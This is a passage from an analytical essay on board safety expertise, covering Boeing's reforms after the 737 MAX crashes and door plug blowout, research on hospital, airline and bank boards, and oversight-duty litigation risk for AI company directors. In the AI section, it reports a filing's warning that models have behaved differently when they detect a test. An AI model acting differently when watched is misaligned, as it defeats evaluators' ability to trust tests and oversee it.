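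Friedlander made the better case for expertise. Directors may receive the reports, he said, but "do they really understand the significance of them?" He thought a board without a safety expert could be lacking, though he did not think every director needed to be one.

Krislov's confidence about the crashes seems misplaced. Boeing's technical pilots knew more about MCAS than almost anyone, and they had misled the FAA about it. If the board had asked for a pilot's report, those same pilots might well have written it. An independent director who could fly the airplane would have been harder to fool, but would have needed time in the simulator and a reason to test an MCAS failure. Zurn concluded that it was not clear a pilot's experience would be better than the experience the settlement already required.

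### The Aerospace Safety Committee

Boeing began changing its board well before the settlement. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Boeing board establishes permanent aerospace safety committee*, the directors approved the new committee in August 2019, five months after the second crash. Giambastiani, the retired admiral who had led the temporary committee, became its first chair, as Flight Safety Foundation's *Boeing Names New Safety Panel* (2019) reported. The board also decided to consider safety experience when choosing directors. In the same announcement, Boeing (2019) published the board's recommendation for a new product safety organization that would report to both the committee and senior management.

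This last change opened a route to the directors that Boeing's internal Safety Review Board had lacked.

Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2021) gave the committee "direct oversight" of everything from engineering to delivery, as far as needed to ensure that Boeing's products were safe. That was a lot for a few part-time directors to oversee. Under Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025), the committee instead reviews the company's safety and quality systems and makes recommendations to the board.

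The newer charter is weaker as written, but it is easier to check whether the committee follows it. At least twice a year, the committee must review the handling of employees' complaints and go over FAA directives with engineering leaders. It must also give the ombudsperson, the chief engineer and the heads of quality and manufacturing a chance to speak to it in private. But the 2025 list of duties no longer mentions pilot training, which is surprising given how little the pilots of the two crashed airplanes had been told about MCAS.

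The committee can hire outside experts at Boeing's expense under both charters, but everything on Zurn's 2026 list of what the committee had received came from inside the company.

### Who joined the board

By March 2026, ten of Boeing's twelve directors had joined since its 2019 annual meeting. The table draws on Boeing's *Proxy Statement*, the document it sends shareholders before they vote. The third column shows whether Boeing lists safety among each director's skills.

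| Director | Joined | Safety listed | Experience | On the safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Richardson | 2019 | Yes | Ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, then the Navy | Yes |
| Akhil Johri | 2020 | No | Finance chief of United Technologies, an aerospace supplier | No |
| Steven Mollenkopf | 2020 | No | Electrical engineer; ran the chip company Qualcomm | No |
| Lynne Doughtie | 2021 | No | Ran the accounting firm KPMG in the United States | No |
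| Stayce Harris | 2021 | Yes | Boeing 747 pilot; Air Force inspector general | Yes |
| David Joyce | 2021 | Yes | Designed jet engines, then ran GE Aviation | Chair |
| David Gitlin | 2022 | Yes | Ran a large maker of aircraft systems | Yes |
| Kelly Ortberg | 2024 | Yes | Boeing's chief executive; ran the avionics company Rockwell Collins | No |
| Mortimer Buckley | 2025 | No | Ran the investment firm Vanguard | No |
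| Bradley Tilden | 2025 | Yes | Ran Alaska Airlines; licensed pilot | Yes |

Gitlin was presumably the extra director the settlement called for, since he arrived in 2022 with long experience of aircraft systems.

Boeing counts eight of its twelve directors as having safety expertise, which is generous. Two of them, Robert Bradway and Lynn Good, were already on the board at the time of both crashes, and the shareholders had sued them. Bradway runs the drug company Amgen. Good ran Duke Energy, which operates nuclear plants, and has chaired the nuclear industry's safety institute. Both probably know a lot about running a dangerous business under close regulation, but their experience did not lead Boeing's board to set up a safety committee before 2019.

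Under the stricter definition of safety expertise, which requires knowledge of the company's own technology, the non-executive directors who qualify are probably Joyce, Harris and Gitlin. Tilden is a closer call because he rose through the airline's finance department. It is also unclear whether Richardson qualifies, because he ran the Navy's reactors and Boeing doesn't make reactors. The same was true of Frank Bowman at BP. Both companies evidently thought that this experience would be useful on the board after an accident.

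Even by this stricter count, the change is large. No non-management director on the board that oversaw the MAX had spent a career designing or building aircraft or their engines. The 2022 board included Joyce, who had, and all five current members of the safety committee have run or flown complicated machines for a living.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the left side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an unused emergency exit. None of the 177 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug in September 2023 so that other workers could repair rivets. Nobody recorded this, and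 the airplane left the factory without the bolts.

In June 2025 the NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the Alaska Airlines door plug blowout was Boeing's failure to give factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow its process for removing parts. It added that the FAA's inspections had failed to make Boeing address repeated breaches of that process. The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention Boeing's directors.

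The door plug accident had almost nothing in common technically with the two crashes. MCAS was a dangerous design that Boeing built as intended, while the door plug accident came from a mistake in assembly. A board that had learned only from MCAS might have concentrated on design and overlooked problems in the factory.

That excuse doesn't work very well for Boeing. The committee's charter had always covered manufacturing, and Joyce, Gitlin, Harris and Richardson had all joined the board by the time the workers opened the plug. Boeing's board had people who understood production, including Joyce, who had spent twelve years running a company that builds jet engines. BP, by contrast, had put its outside expert in refining before Deepwater Horizon, while the danger was in drilling.

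The directors could not have known about four particular bolts, but they could have known that Boeing's workers had broken its rules on removing parts many times. A count of unrecorded removals at each factory would have been a good leading indicator, much like overdue inspections at BP. A director with a manufacturing background would have been more likely than most to think of asking for one. But a removal that nobody records doesn't show up in a database, so somebody would have had to compare airplanes with their paperwork.

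### What employees were willing to report

In February 2024, seven weeks after the door plug accident, an expert panel convened by the FAA published its review of Boeing's safety culture. Congress had ordered the review after the MAX crashes, and the panel had been working for almost a year, so it was not investigating the accident. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Employees thought Boeing's safety procedures were complicated and confusing, and some doubted that they could report a problem without retaliation.

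The union for Boeing's engineers agreed. In a memo that April, SPEEA (2024) wrote that its members remained sceptical that Boeing's internal reporting was really anonymous, and that others did not know where to report anonymously. The union had an interest in describing the existing channels as inadequate, because it was asking Boeing for a role in handling complaints, but the panel had no such interest and had heard much the same thing.

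These doubts matter to the board because the safety committee relies partly on employees' complaints. As with BP's incident counts, a fall in complaints may only mean that employees are afraid to make them. An aerospace engineer on the committee is no better at noticing this than any other director. The best check is probably to visit a factory and talk to workers without their managers present, and Boeing reports that each director now regularly visits its production sites.

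The ombudsperson program did not solve the problem even for the employees it was meant to protect. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the certification unit to sign off on a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the member had decided the airplane did not meet the standards. The program should have been running for a year or more when this allegedly happened. It may have helped in other cases that outsiders don't know about, because its work is confidential.

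### Prosecutors and shareholders

The criminal case over the MAX ended without a conviction. In the 2021 agreement that let Boeing avoid prosecution, the U.S. Department of Justice credited the company with creating the board's safety committee and with having all its engineers report through the chief engineer. In May 2024 the department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. The department asked the court to accept the plea, but Judge Reed O'Connor refused in December 2024.

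The department settled for less the following year. Boeing (2025) disclosed a non-prosecution agreement dated 29 May, and in November O'Connor dismissed the charge at the department's request, though he doubted that dismissing it was in the public interest. The alleged breach concerned fraud rather than airplane safety, but it suggests that prosecutors had given Boeing credit for new structures before anyone knew whether they worked.

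Shareholders had meanwhile brought other suits, including a derivative suit in federal court under the law on proxy statements. A judge approved a settlement of that suit in December 2022. The insurers again paid Boeing, this time $6.25 million, according to Boeing's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative and Class Actions*. Boeing also changed a bylaw so that shareholders could bring such suits in federal court. The plaintiffs' law firm, Cohen Milstein, valued the bylaw change at more than $100 million, a figure that is hard to check. The settlement included no terms about directors' experience.

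Zurn's 2026 opinion in a later Delaware derivative suit describes the safety committee's frequent meetings. Shareholders would find it very hard to bring a no-system claim against a board with such a committee. They would have to bring a red-flag claim instead, and a committee that meets often and asks for follow-up reports can usually show that it responded to warnings. Boeing's reforms have therefore made its directors much safer from lawsuits, though they may or may not have made passengers safer.

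### Changes since the accident

David Calhoun, the former lead director who had become chief executive in 2020, left the job in 2024. His replacement, Kelly Ortberg, is a mechanical engineer with more than 35 years in the aerospace industry. Mollenkopf became board chair that year. The safety committee met 12 times in 2024, according to Fintool's *David Joyce*, and Joyce joined Mollenkopf in Boeing's meetings with shareholders about the accident.

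Boeing has also bought Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that makes the 737's fuselage. Boeing surveyed all its employees about its culture, surveyed them again nine months later, and plans to do so every year. The surveys could be very useful to the directors if they see the results for each factory, because a company-wide average could hide a bad site, as BP's reports did.

Boeing now publishes an annual report from its chief aerospace safety officer and has a website on safety and quality. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, Mollenkopf cited 600 commercial deliveries in 2025, the most since 2018, and a higher rate of 737 production. Those figures show the factories are working faster. The FAA's decision to restore some of Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates is better evidence about safety, because the FAA had good reason to be careful after 2024.

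### Too little change or too little time?

One reading is that the settlement improved Boeing's board, where lawyers could see the change, but not its factory. By the time of the accident, Boeing had had a safety committee for four years and expert directors for at least two. The committee met often and read a great deal, but workers in Renton still removed parts without recording it, and employees still doubted that it was safe to speak up.

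Defenders of the board can reply that directors need years to change a company of this size. A director who joined in 2021 had to learn the business, persuade colleagues and executives, and wait for new training and procedures to reach tens of thousands of workers. Mollenkopf wrote in 2026 that culture change on this scale "takes time". Most of the improvements Boeing now cites came in 2025, which is roughly when one might have expected them given these delays.

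The first reading is right about the factory, but one accident cannot show that the new directors made no difference. Without them there might have been more accidents, or worse ones. The second reading, that change takes time, is plausible but could excuse almost any result. The timing also weakens it, because Boeing moved fastest after January 2024, when the FAA stopped it from increasing MAX production and airlines were furious, and a board without engineers would have felt the same pressure.

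The directors' expertise may have mattered most in choosing Ortberg, since no other decision they make affects so many people at Boeing. Directors who have built aircraft engines are probably better at judging whether a candidate can run an aircraft factory. But Boeing's chief executive in 2018 was an aerospace engineer, and he assured the other directors that the MAX was safe.

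## Whether directors with safety expertise make companies safer

BP and Boeing attracted attention because they had disasters. Nobody held an inquiry into the boards of oil companies that had no refinery explosion, so the two cases don't show how many of those boards also lacked a safety expert.

### The selection problem

Suppose 90 out of 100 hazardous companies have no safety expert on the board, and that experts make no difference to the risk of a disaster. If two of the 100 companies have disasters, there is an 81 percent chance that neither had an expert. Investigators who looked only at those two companies might well blame the accidents on the lack of an expert. To learn whether that lack mattered, they would have to compare accident rates at companies with and without experts.

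Even that comparison can mislead, because companies do not choose directors at random. BP and Boeing both recruited directors with safety backgrounds after their accidents. If many companies do this, experts will tend to sit on the boards of companies with bad records and will look useless or even harmful. Boeing had much more relevant expertise on its board when the door plug blew out than when the MAX crashed, but that is no reason to think the new directors caused the blowout. The bias can also run the other way, making experts look more useful than they are, if companies that already take safety seriously are the ones that appoint them.

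Nobody has randomly assigned expert directors to some companies and not others, though doing so would solve the problem. Researchers have instead followed the same organizations over time, compared similar ones, or looked for rules that forced some boards to change.

### Doctors on hospital boards

The most useful evidence comes from hospitals, because there are many of them, they do similar work, and enough patients die that a difference in death rates can reflect more than chance. Doctors also have something close to safety expertise, since they know how treatment can harm people.

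Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas (2013), in *Clinicians on the board*, examined the backgrounds of directors at English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, using 240 yearly observations from 2006 to 2009. Clinicians made up 26 percent of the average board, and boards with a larger share of them had better quality ratings from the national regulator and lower death rates. The benefit came mainly from doctors, with weaker evidence for nurses. The researchers also tested whether doctors had joined hospitals that were already successful, and concluded that this did not explain the result.

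The regulator's ratings relied heavily on hospitals' own assessments, so doctors may have raised the ratings partly by helping their hospitals write better assessments. Death rates are harder to manipulate, but they do not separate preventable deaths from the rest. A bigger problem in applying this evidence to BP is that most of these clinicians were executives, such as the medical director, who worked in the hospital every day, whereas the CSB had asked BP for a non-executive.

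*Doctors in leadership roles* (Kirkpatrick, Altanlar and Veronesi, 2023) compared hospital trusts that had at least two doctors in senior management with matched trusts that had fewer, using data on about 130 trusts from 2013 to 2017. The trusts with more doctors had lower infection rates and more satisfied patients. Infection rates are a good outcome to study because managers can do a lot about them, for instance through spending and staff training. But the study counted both board members and people who reported to the board as senior management, so it cannot isolate the effect of directors. Matching also accounts only for differences between hospitals that the researchers could measure.

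There is also some evidence on board committees. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, a systematic review, includes a 2009 survey of 490 American hospitals by Jiang and colleagues. The table shows average scores for deaths, adjusted for how sick the patients were. Lower scores are better.

| What the board did | Hospitals that did it | Hospitals that did not |
|---|---|---|
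| Had a quality committee | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Put quality on the agenda of its meetings | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Set strategic goals for quality | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Tied executives' evaluations to quality and safety | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Received reports on corrective action after adverse events | 7.0 | 6.6 |

Hospitals with a quality committee had a death score about a fifth lower than those without. The committee probably doesn't explain all of this large difference, because hospital presidents and chief executives described their own boards, and a well-run hospital is likely to follow several of the practices in the table at once. Surprisingly, boards that heard how managers had responded to specific failures (last row) did no better than boards that did not, and the small difference could easily be chance. Boeing's safety committee receives many reports of this kind.

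Reviewers disagree about how strong this research is. In *Clinical leadership and hospital performance*, all but one of the studies of care quality had results favoring clinicians in leadership roles. However, a 2017 review by Clay-Williams and colleagues, cited by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, rated only two of 16 quantitative studies as good. Weak studies may agree because they share a flaw, such as failing to account for good hospitals attracting doctors who want to lead. In *Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals*, for example, patients were more willing to recommend hospitals with physician chief executives, but the correlation disappeared once researchers controlled for other differences.

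The hospital research modestly supports the idea that people who understand the work make an organization safer when they help run it. It provides less evidence about outsiders who visit a few times a year.

### Airlines

*Flying safe*, by Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, comes closest to studying the link between directors and catastrophic accidents. It uses accident records for 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016, and board data for 107 of them. Using a statistical model of accident counts, the study found that airlines with better-qualified directors had fewer accidents the following year. In the main estimate, one extra qualification per director was associated with about 86 percent fewer accidents.

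This effect is too large to be believable. The average director had about two qualifications, so the estimate implies that a third qualification would nearly eliminate accidents. In the raw figures, directors averaged 1.94 qualifications in years when their airline had an accident and 1.95 in years when it did not. The effect therefore appears only after statistical adjustment, and it rests on fewer than 100 airline-years with accidents. It is also a little odd that the model produces estimates for things that never change within an airline, such as the origin of its country's legal system, because a model that gives each airline its own baseline cannot normally estimate their effects.

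Even if the estimate were right, it would not be about safety expertise, because Khadivar and colleagues counted academic and professional qualifications of every kind. A director with a law degree and an MBA scores higher than a retired accident investigator with one engineering degree.

### Workplace injuries and product recalls

The study with the cleanest design tested directors' independence, not their expertise. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require that most of a listed company's directors be independent. Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang compared workplaces at companies that had to change their boards with those at companies that already complied. They reported in *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that injury and illness rates at the companies that had to change fell by 9 percent of the average, relative to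 the others, and that the chance of violating federal safety standards fell by 17 percent of its average.

The exchanges forced this change on companies, so it is harder to argue that safe companies chose it. The sample was also large, with almost 35,000 yearly observations of individual workplaces, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*. But the companies that had to change started out with nearly 4.4 more cases a year per 100 full-time employees, and some of them might have caught up anyway. Other research on the board reforms of that period found that injuries rose, so the question is not settled. The study also measured personal safety, which was improving at Texas City before the explosion.

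Guo and Wang traced the improvement to companies spending more on safety and being more likely to include safety targets in the chief executive's pay. Neither change requires an engineer on the board. If the result is right, directors can make companies somewhat safer just by being more independent of management.

The nearest research on product recalls concerns women on boards. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* covers 4,271 recalls of medical products from 2002 to 2013. Friedman reports in *A lifesaving reason to have more women on boards* that companies with female directors announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than companies with all-male boards. This suggests that a board's makeup may affect safety decisions, but the researchers did not measure what the directors knew about medical devices.

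Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues (2021), in *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety*, searched for all literature on the subject up to May 2017. They found 49 sources, only 28 of them mainly empirical, and none tested how a board's activities affect safety. Eight discussed directors' competence, fewer than discussed any other theme. One Canadian study in the review found no evidence that members of safety committees had any formal qualification in safety, and its author remarked that nobody would accept the same lack of qualifications on a finance committee.

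### Banks with expert boards

The best-known evidence against expert directors comes from banking. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) compared US banks before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis, by both accounting and share-price measures. They performed slightly better than other banks in those years and much worse during the crisis. An earlier version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?* (2010), found that the link between expertise and poor returns in the crisis was stronger at larger banks.

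*Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) found a similar pattern at 200 small German cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks whose supervisory boards had more financial expertise took more risk and performed no better.

Minton and colleagues thought their evidence fitted the explanation that the financial experts supported taking more risk. It does not show that the experts failed to see danger. Financial expertise includes knowing how to profit from risk, and shareholders may have wanted directors to use that knowledge. The closest equivalent on BP's board would have been a successful refining executive, not a process safety specialist. Banks planning a complicated and risky strategy may also have chosen directors who could understand it. The crisis hit all the American banks at once, so the sample covers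 only one crisis despite including many banks.

Almandoz and Tilcsik avoided this last problem in *When experts become liabilities* by studying local banks over a much longer period, 17 years. Their sample included more than 1,300 banks, according to IESE (2016). They counted directors as experts if they had spent most of their careers in banking. Banks with a high proportion of such directors were more likely to fail, and the researchers expected the danger to be greatest when decisions were most uncertain, for instance when a bank was growing fast.

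The proportion matters. In an article for the London School of Economics, Almandoz contrasted a ten-member board that had five bankers with one that had two. IESE's summary still suggested having at least a couple. The study is therefore a warning against filling a board with people from one industry, but a weak argument against the single director that the CSB wanted at BP. It may be more relevant to Boeing, where about half the directors in March 2026 had come from aerospace companies or airlines.

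### How an expert could help, and how it could go wrong

The main argument for having an expert on the board is that he or she can notice what a report leaves out. The best statistical evidence for this comes from accounting. *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (Wang, Xie and Zhu, 2015) found that companies manipulated their reported earnings less when the audit committee included independent directors who knew the industry. Those directors presumably have a better idea of what the numbers should look like. A director who knows refineries might be similarly hard to fool about overdue inspections. However, omissions are easier to spot in accounts, because accounts have to follow detailed rules and auditors check them.

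*How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?* reports observations of the boards of 15 English health care organizations at work. The organizations that were best at improving quality had at least three clinicians on the board. These clinicians explained why figures had gone up or down, connected data on staffing with data on patients' experience, and added what they had heard on the wards. At the weakest organizations, the clinicians said very little. This is unusually direct evidence that experts can help a board interpret its information, though it also shows that appointing them is not enough.

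The other directors may stop asking questions once an expert joins the board. On Boeing's temporary safety committee, for example, only the retired admiral attended most of the fact-finding sessions. In the literature that Ebbevi and colleagues reviewed, some writers recommended putting one director in charge of safety, but others feared that this person would become a scapegoat. Splitting the job among several directors avoids that problem but risks leaving nobody feeling responsible.

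Experts from the industry may also share its blind spots. Transocean's board knew drilling and still judged safety largely by injuries. Doctors may also use a board seat to defend their own profession or specialty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe this as a real risk, even though their results favor doctors as directors. A director from a different hazardous industry might be less attached to the company's habits, but would also know less about its equipment.

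Finally, directors see little between meetings. The Pike River Royal Commission, which investigated the New Zealand mine explosion, observed that the board of a large company is cut off from day-to-day operating decisions. Khadivar and colleagues found that airlines had about 70 percent more accidents for each additional outside directorship that their directors held on average. That estimate comes from the same doubtful model as their estimate for qualifications, but it is plausible that a director who sits on four other boards will read the safety reports less carefully.

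Most of the statistical studies cannot distinguish between these mechanisms because they link directors' backgrounds to outcomes, such as deaths or bank failures, without data on what happened in the boardroom. If an expert catches more omissions but makes the other directors complacent, the two effects could cancel out, and a researcher would find no overall effect. Deference, shared assumptions or overconfidence could each explain the failures of banks with many bankers on the board. Froneberg and colleagues suggested overconfidence for their German banks. Only the researchers who sat in on meetings could see experts asking and answering questions, and they could not tell whether those questions had saved lives.

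### Why there is no such study of explosions

There appears to be no good study of whether safety experts on boards prevent refinery explosions, mine disasters or crashes caused by an aircraft's design. The main obstacle is that these accidents are rare. Suppose that having an expert on the board halves a company's chance of a major accident each year, from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting even this large an effect at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 9,400 years of records from companies with experts and as many from companies without. With 100 companies, half of them with experts, collecting those records would take nearly 190 years.

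Researchers could count smaller events instead, such as leaks. These are common enough, but a good safety director might persuade workers to report more of them, so the count could rise while the plant was getting safer. Overdue inspections are probably a better measure, but only if everyone counts them the same way, and BP's own refineries did not.

Pooling many industries would give researchers more accidents to study, but they would have to decide who counts as an expert in each industry. Commercial databases record directors' degrees and previous jobs, but not whether they understand how a distillation tower can overfill, so researchers would have to judge this from thousands of biographies.

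The best evidence would come from a rule that applied to some companies and not others. Britain's 2009 principle that at least one director should be conversant in process safety might offer a rough test if researchers compared leaks at British sites before and after it with leaks at similar sites elsewhere in Europe. But the Buncefield explosion led to other safety improvements in Britain at about the same time, and their effects would be hard to separate from those of the directors.

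## How the duty to oversee safety applies to directors of AI companies

No Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim (a claim that directors failed in their duty of oversight) about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026), so predictions have to rely on cases about other products. Judging by those cases, a suit like the one Boeing's directors settled in 2021 would probably fail against the directors of Anthropic or OpenAI, because both companies have written arrangements for telling directors about safety. A suit would have a better chance if the directors knew that the company was breaking a safety law and let it continue.

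### Who could sue

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's business took the same form in October 2025, under the control of a nonprofit foundation. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation. SpaceX, which has absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, is a Texas corporation. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies block derivative suits by anyone with less than 3 percent of the shares, and 3 percent of SpaceX would be worth tens of billions of dollars.

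The directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware's Court of Chancery confirmed this in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, as Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) explained. The public cannot enforce this duty. Under Delaware's statute, only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. An informed director with no conflict of interest satisfies the duty if a person of sound judgment could have made the same decision.

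The Caremark duty also applies, because these directors still owe the company loyalty. The 2 percent threshold probably does not apply to a Caremark claim, so almost any Anthropic shareholder could bring one. But shareholders can normally sue only over events that happened while they owned shares. The people who bought into Anthropic's $81.3 billion offering in November 2026 could not sue over anything the board did before then. Earlier investors could, but some of the biggest, such as Amazon and Google, are also Anthropic's business partners and may not want to.

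OpenAI's directors also answer to the OpenAI Foundation, which can remove every one of them without going to court, and to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The attorneys general reviewed the company's 2025 restructuring and reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI does not keep to their conditions.

### Anthropic's board and its shareholders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board but does not fully control that majority. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the trust as able to appoint and remove four of the seven directors. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) specifies that the trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, whom it can appoint or remove only with the consent of a board committee that the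 founders are expected to control.

The seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining three seats. In the filing, Anthropic warns ordinary shareholders that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

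Shareholders who cannot vote directors out have more reason to sue them, but the same structure makes suing harder. To take over the company's claim, a shareholder would have to show that at least four of the seven directors could not fairly decide whether to sue. A judge would probably be quite willing to trust directors whom the trust had chosen, unless those directors were likely to be liable.

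The filing is also evidence of what the directors know. According to Gadinis, Anthropic warns in it that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that the company may lose track of its own processes as its AI, Claude, writes most of its code. A majority of the board must sign such a filing, so those directors could hardly claim later that they did not know about these problems.

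The filing is less clear about who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that the decision goes to the board. The trustees do not make it, since the filing denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. The arrangement is a little like Boeing's in 2011, when the board left the MAX's final specifications to the chief executive. Delegating the decision is lawful, but the directors would still need to hear how it was made.

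### Why the duty probably covers AI safety

In *Marchand*, the ice cream case, Delaware's Supreme Court expected directors to try to monitor whatever safety risk is central to the business. AI is nearly all that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Anthropic's corporate purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI, and its filing lists "existential risks to humanity" among the dangers, as Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* noted. Its directors could hardly argue that safety is not central to the business. Alphabet's directors might have a little more room to argue that, because the company has several other large businesses.

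The second part of the argument is that AI companies are now subject to safety laws. Until recently, very little law dealt specifically with the dangers of advanced AI. The change matters because Delaware's judges treat directors who ignore lawbreaking more severely than directors who misjudge risk.

| Law or agreement | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days |
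| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours to report incidents |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
| California's and Delaware's conditions on OpenAI | Agreed in October 2025 | Put the mission ahead of profit on safety and security |

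The part of SB 53 that matters most for directors is the requirement that the largest developers comply with their own published frameworks. Since the start of 2026, a developer covered by this requirement that releases a model without doing the tests it promised may be breaking the law as well as its word, in which case a director who finds out has learned of illegal conduct.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let employees report catastrophic risks anonymously, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. BP's and Boeing's directors had no comparable reporting channel. If SB 53's channel works, directors will find it much harder to say that middle managers never passed a warning on to them.

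The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, suggests that a board committee or another independent body oversee systemic risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. The state laws may not last, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI rules in court.

OpenAI has the strictest terms. Its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) provides for a clause in the business's charter that makes directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues, so they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* described a similar Delaware condition that puts safety and security before shareholders' interests. On paper, OpenAI's directors cannot defend a risky release as a reasonable attempt to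 make money, as most directors can.

This difference is real, but it might be hard to enforce. A director who approves a release can almost always say that it served the mission. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that many directors sit on both the foundation's board and the company's, and that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

### Why a suit would probably fail anyway

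The directors won the closest precedent for a technology company, a lawsuit over a cyberattack on SolarWinds. The company made software that businesses and government agencies used to manage their networks. Russian hackers inserted malicious code into an update, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. According to the complaint, the full board never discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack became public, and the responsible committee received only one briefing on it.

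In 2022 Judge Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, and the state's Supreme Court later affirmed the result. Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was critical to a company like SolarWinds. But SolarWinds had not broken any law by being hacked, and he doubted that directors could be liable for failing to monitor a business risk, except perhaps in an extreme case. The board had committees to oversee cybersecurity, and in his view their poor reporting to the full board did not amount to bad faith.

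Stephen Bainbridge wrote in *Caremark and Enterprise Risk Management* (2009) that nothing in the doctrine strictly limits the duty of oversight to illegal conduct. But he warned that managing risk is so closely tied to taking it that judges who review how directors manage risk will end up second-guessing which risks they take. That is especially true of AI, where the decision to release a model is both the main safety decision and the main commercial one.

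The new statutes only partly solve this problem for shareholders. SB 53 mostly requires companies to have, publish and follow a plan, and does not set a maximum level of danger. A company could comply and still release a model that helps somebody do terrible damage. A court might then treat a shareholder lawsuit much like SolarWinds.

Proving bad faith is the bigger obstacle, as Boeing's second derivative suit shows. On 13 August 2026 Zurn, who had let the first suit go ahead, dismissed the claims over the door plug blowout. The shareholders had listed 95 pages of alleged red flags, mostly drawn from the board's own safety reports. Zurn replied that if everything is a red flag, "then nothing is". *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and Weiden) explains that routine business risks do not count, and that a warning counts only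 if it reached the directors, made the need for action obvious, and concerned misconduct similar to what later caused the harm.

One of the rejected warnings came in 2022 and 2023, when the directors received reports that workers had for years not followed Boeing's stamping rules, which required them to document when they removed and replaced parts. Before the accident, an undocumented removal of this kind left the door plug without its bolts. Zurn held that the reports did not require the board to act because management was already working on the problem, though without much success. The ruling is hard on the shareholders, but the opposite ruling would punish boards for asking for detailed reports.

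Zurn also noted in the opinion that the safety committee's members had relevant expertise. Such expertise makes it harder to believe a claim that directors were not trying. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley wrote in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that detailed records of an engaged board help to defeat such suits. Their firm represented Boeing's directors, but the ruling supports their view.

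Finally, a derivative suit recovers the company's losses, but an AI disaster might mostly harm other people. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn a company $20 billion, with a 1 percent chance of a disaster that does $5 trillion of harm and destroys the company, which is worth $1 trillion. The company's own expected loss is $10 billion, so the release is a good bet for shareholders, even though the expected harm to everyone is $50 billion, far more than the company would earn.

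Fines are too small to close the gap. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate Mowshowitz gave.

### Claims that have survived

Some recent claims have survived motions to dismiss, and they suggest what a plausible AI case would look like. In *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), shareholders of Regions Bank alleged that its directors knew of an illegal practice and let it continue for a year and a half while they looked for a way to replace the revenue. Judge Kathaleen McCormick let the case proceed. She treated a former executive's complaint as a red flag and considered together several warnings that would not have been enough separately. Yim and colleagues thought she took a broader view of the duty than Zurn did, though the facts were also worse.

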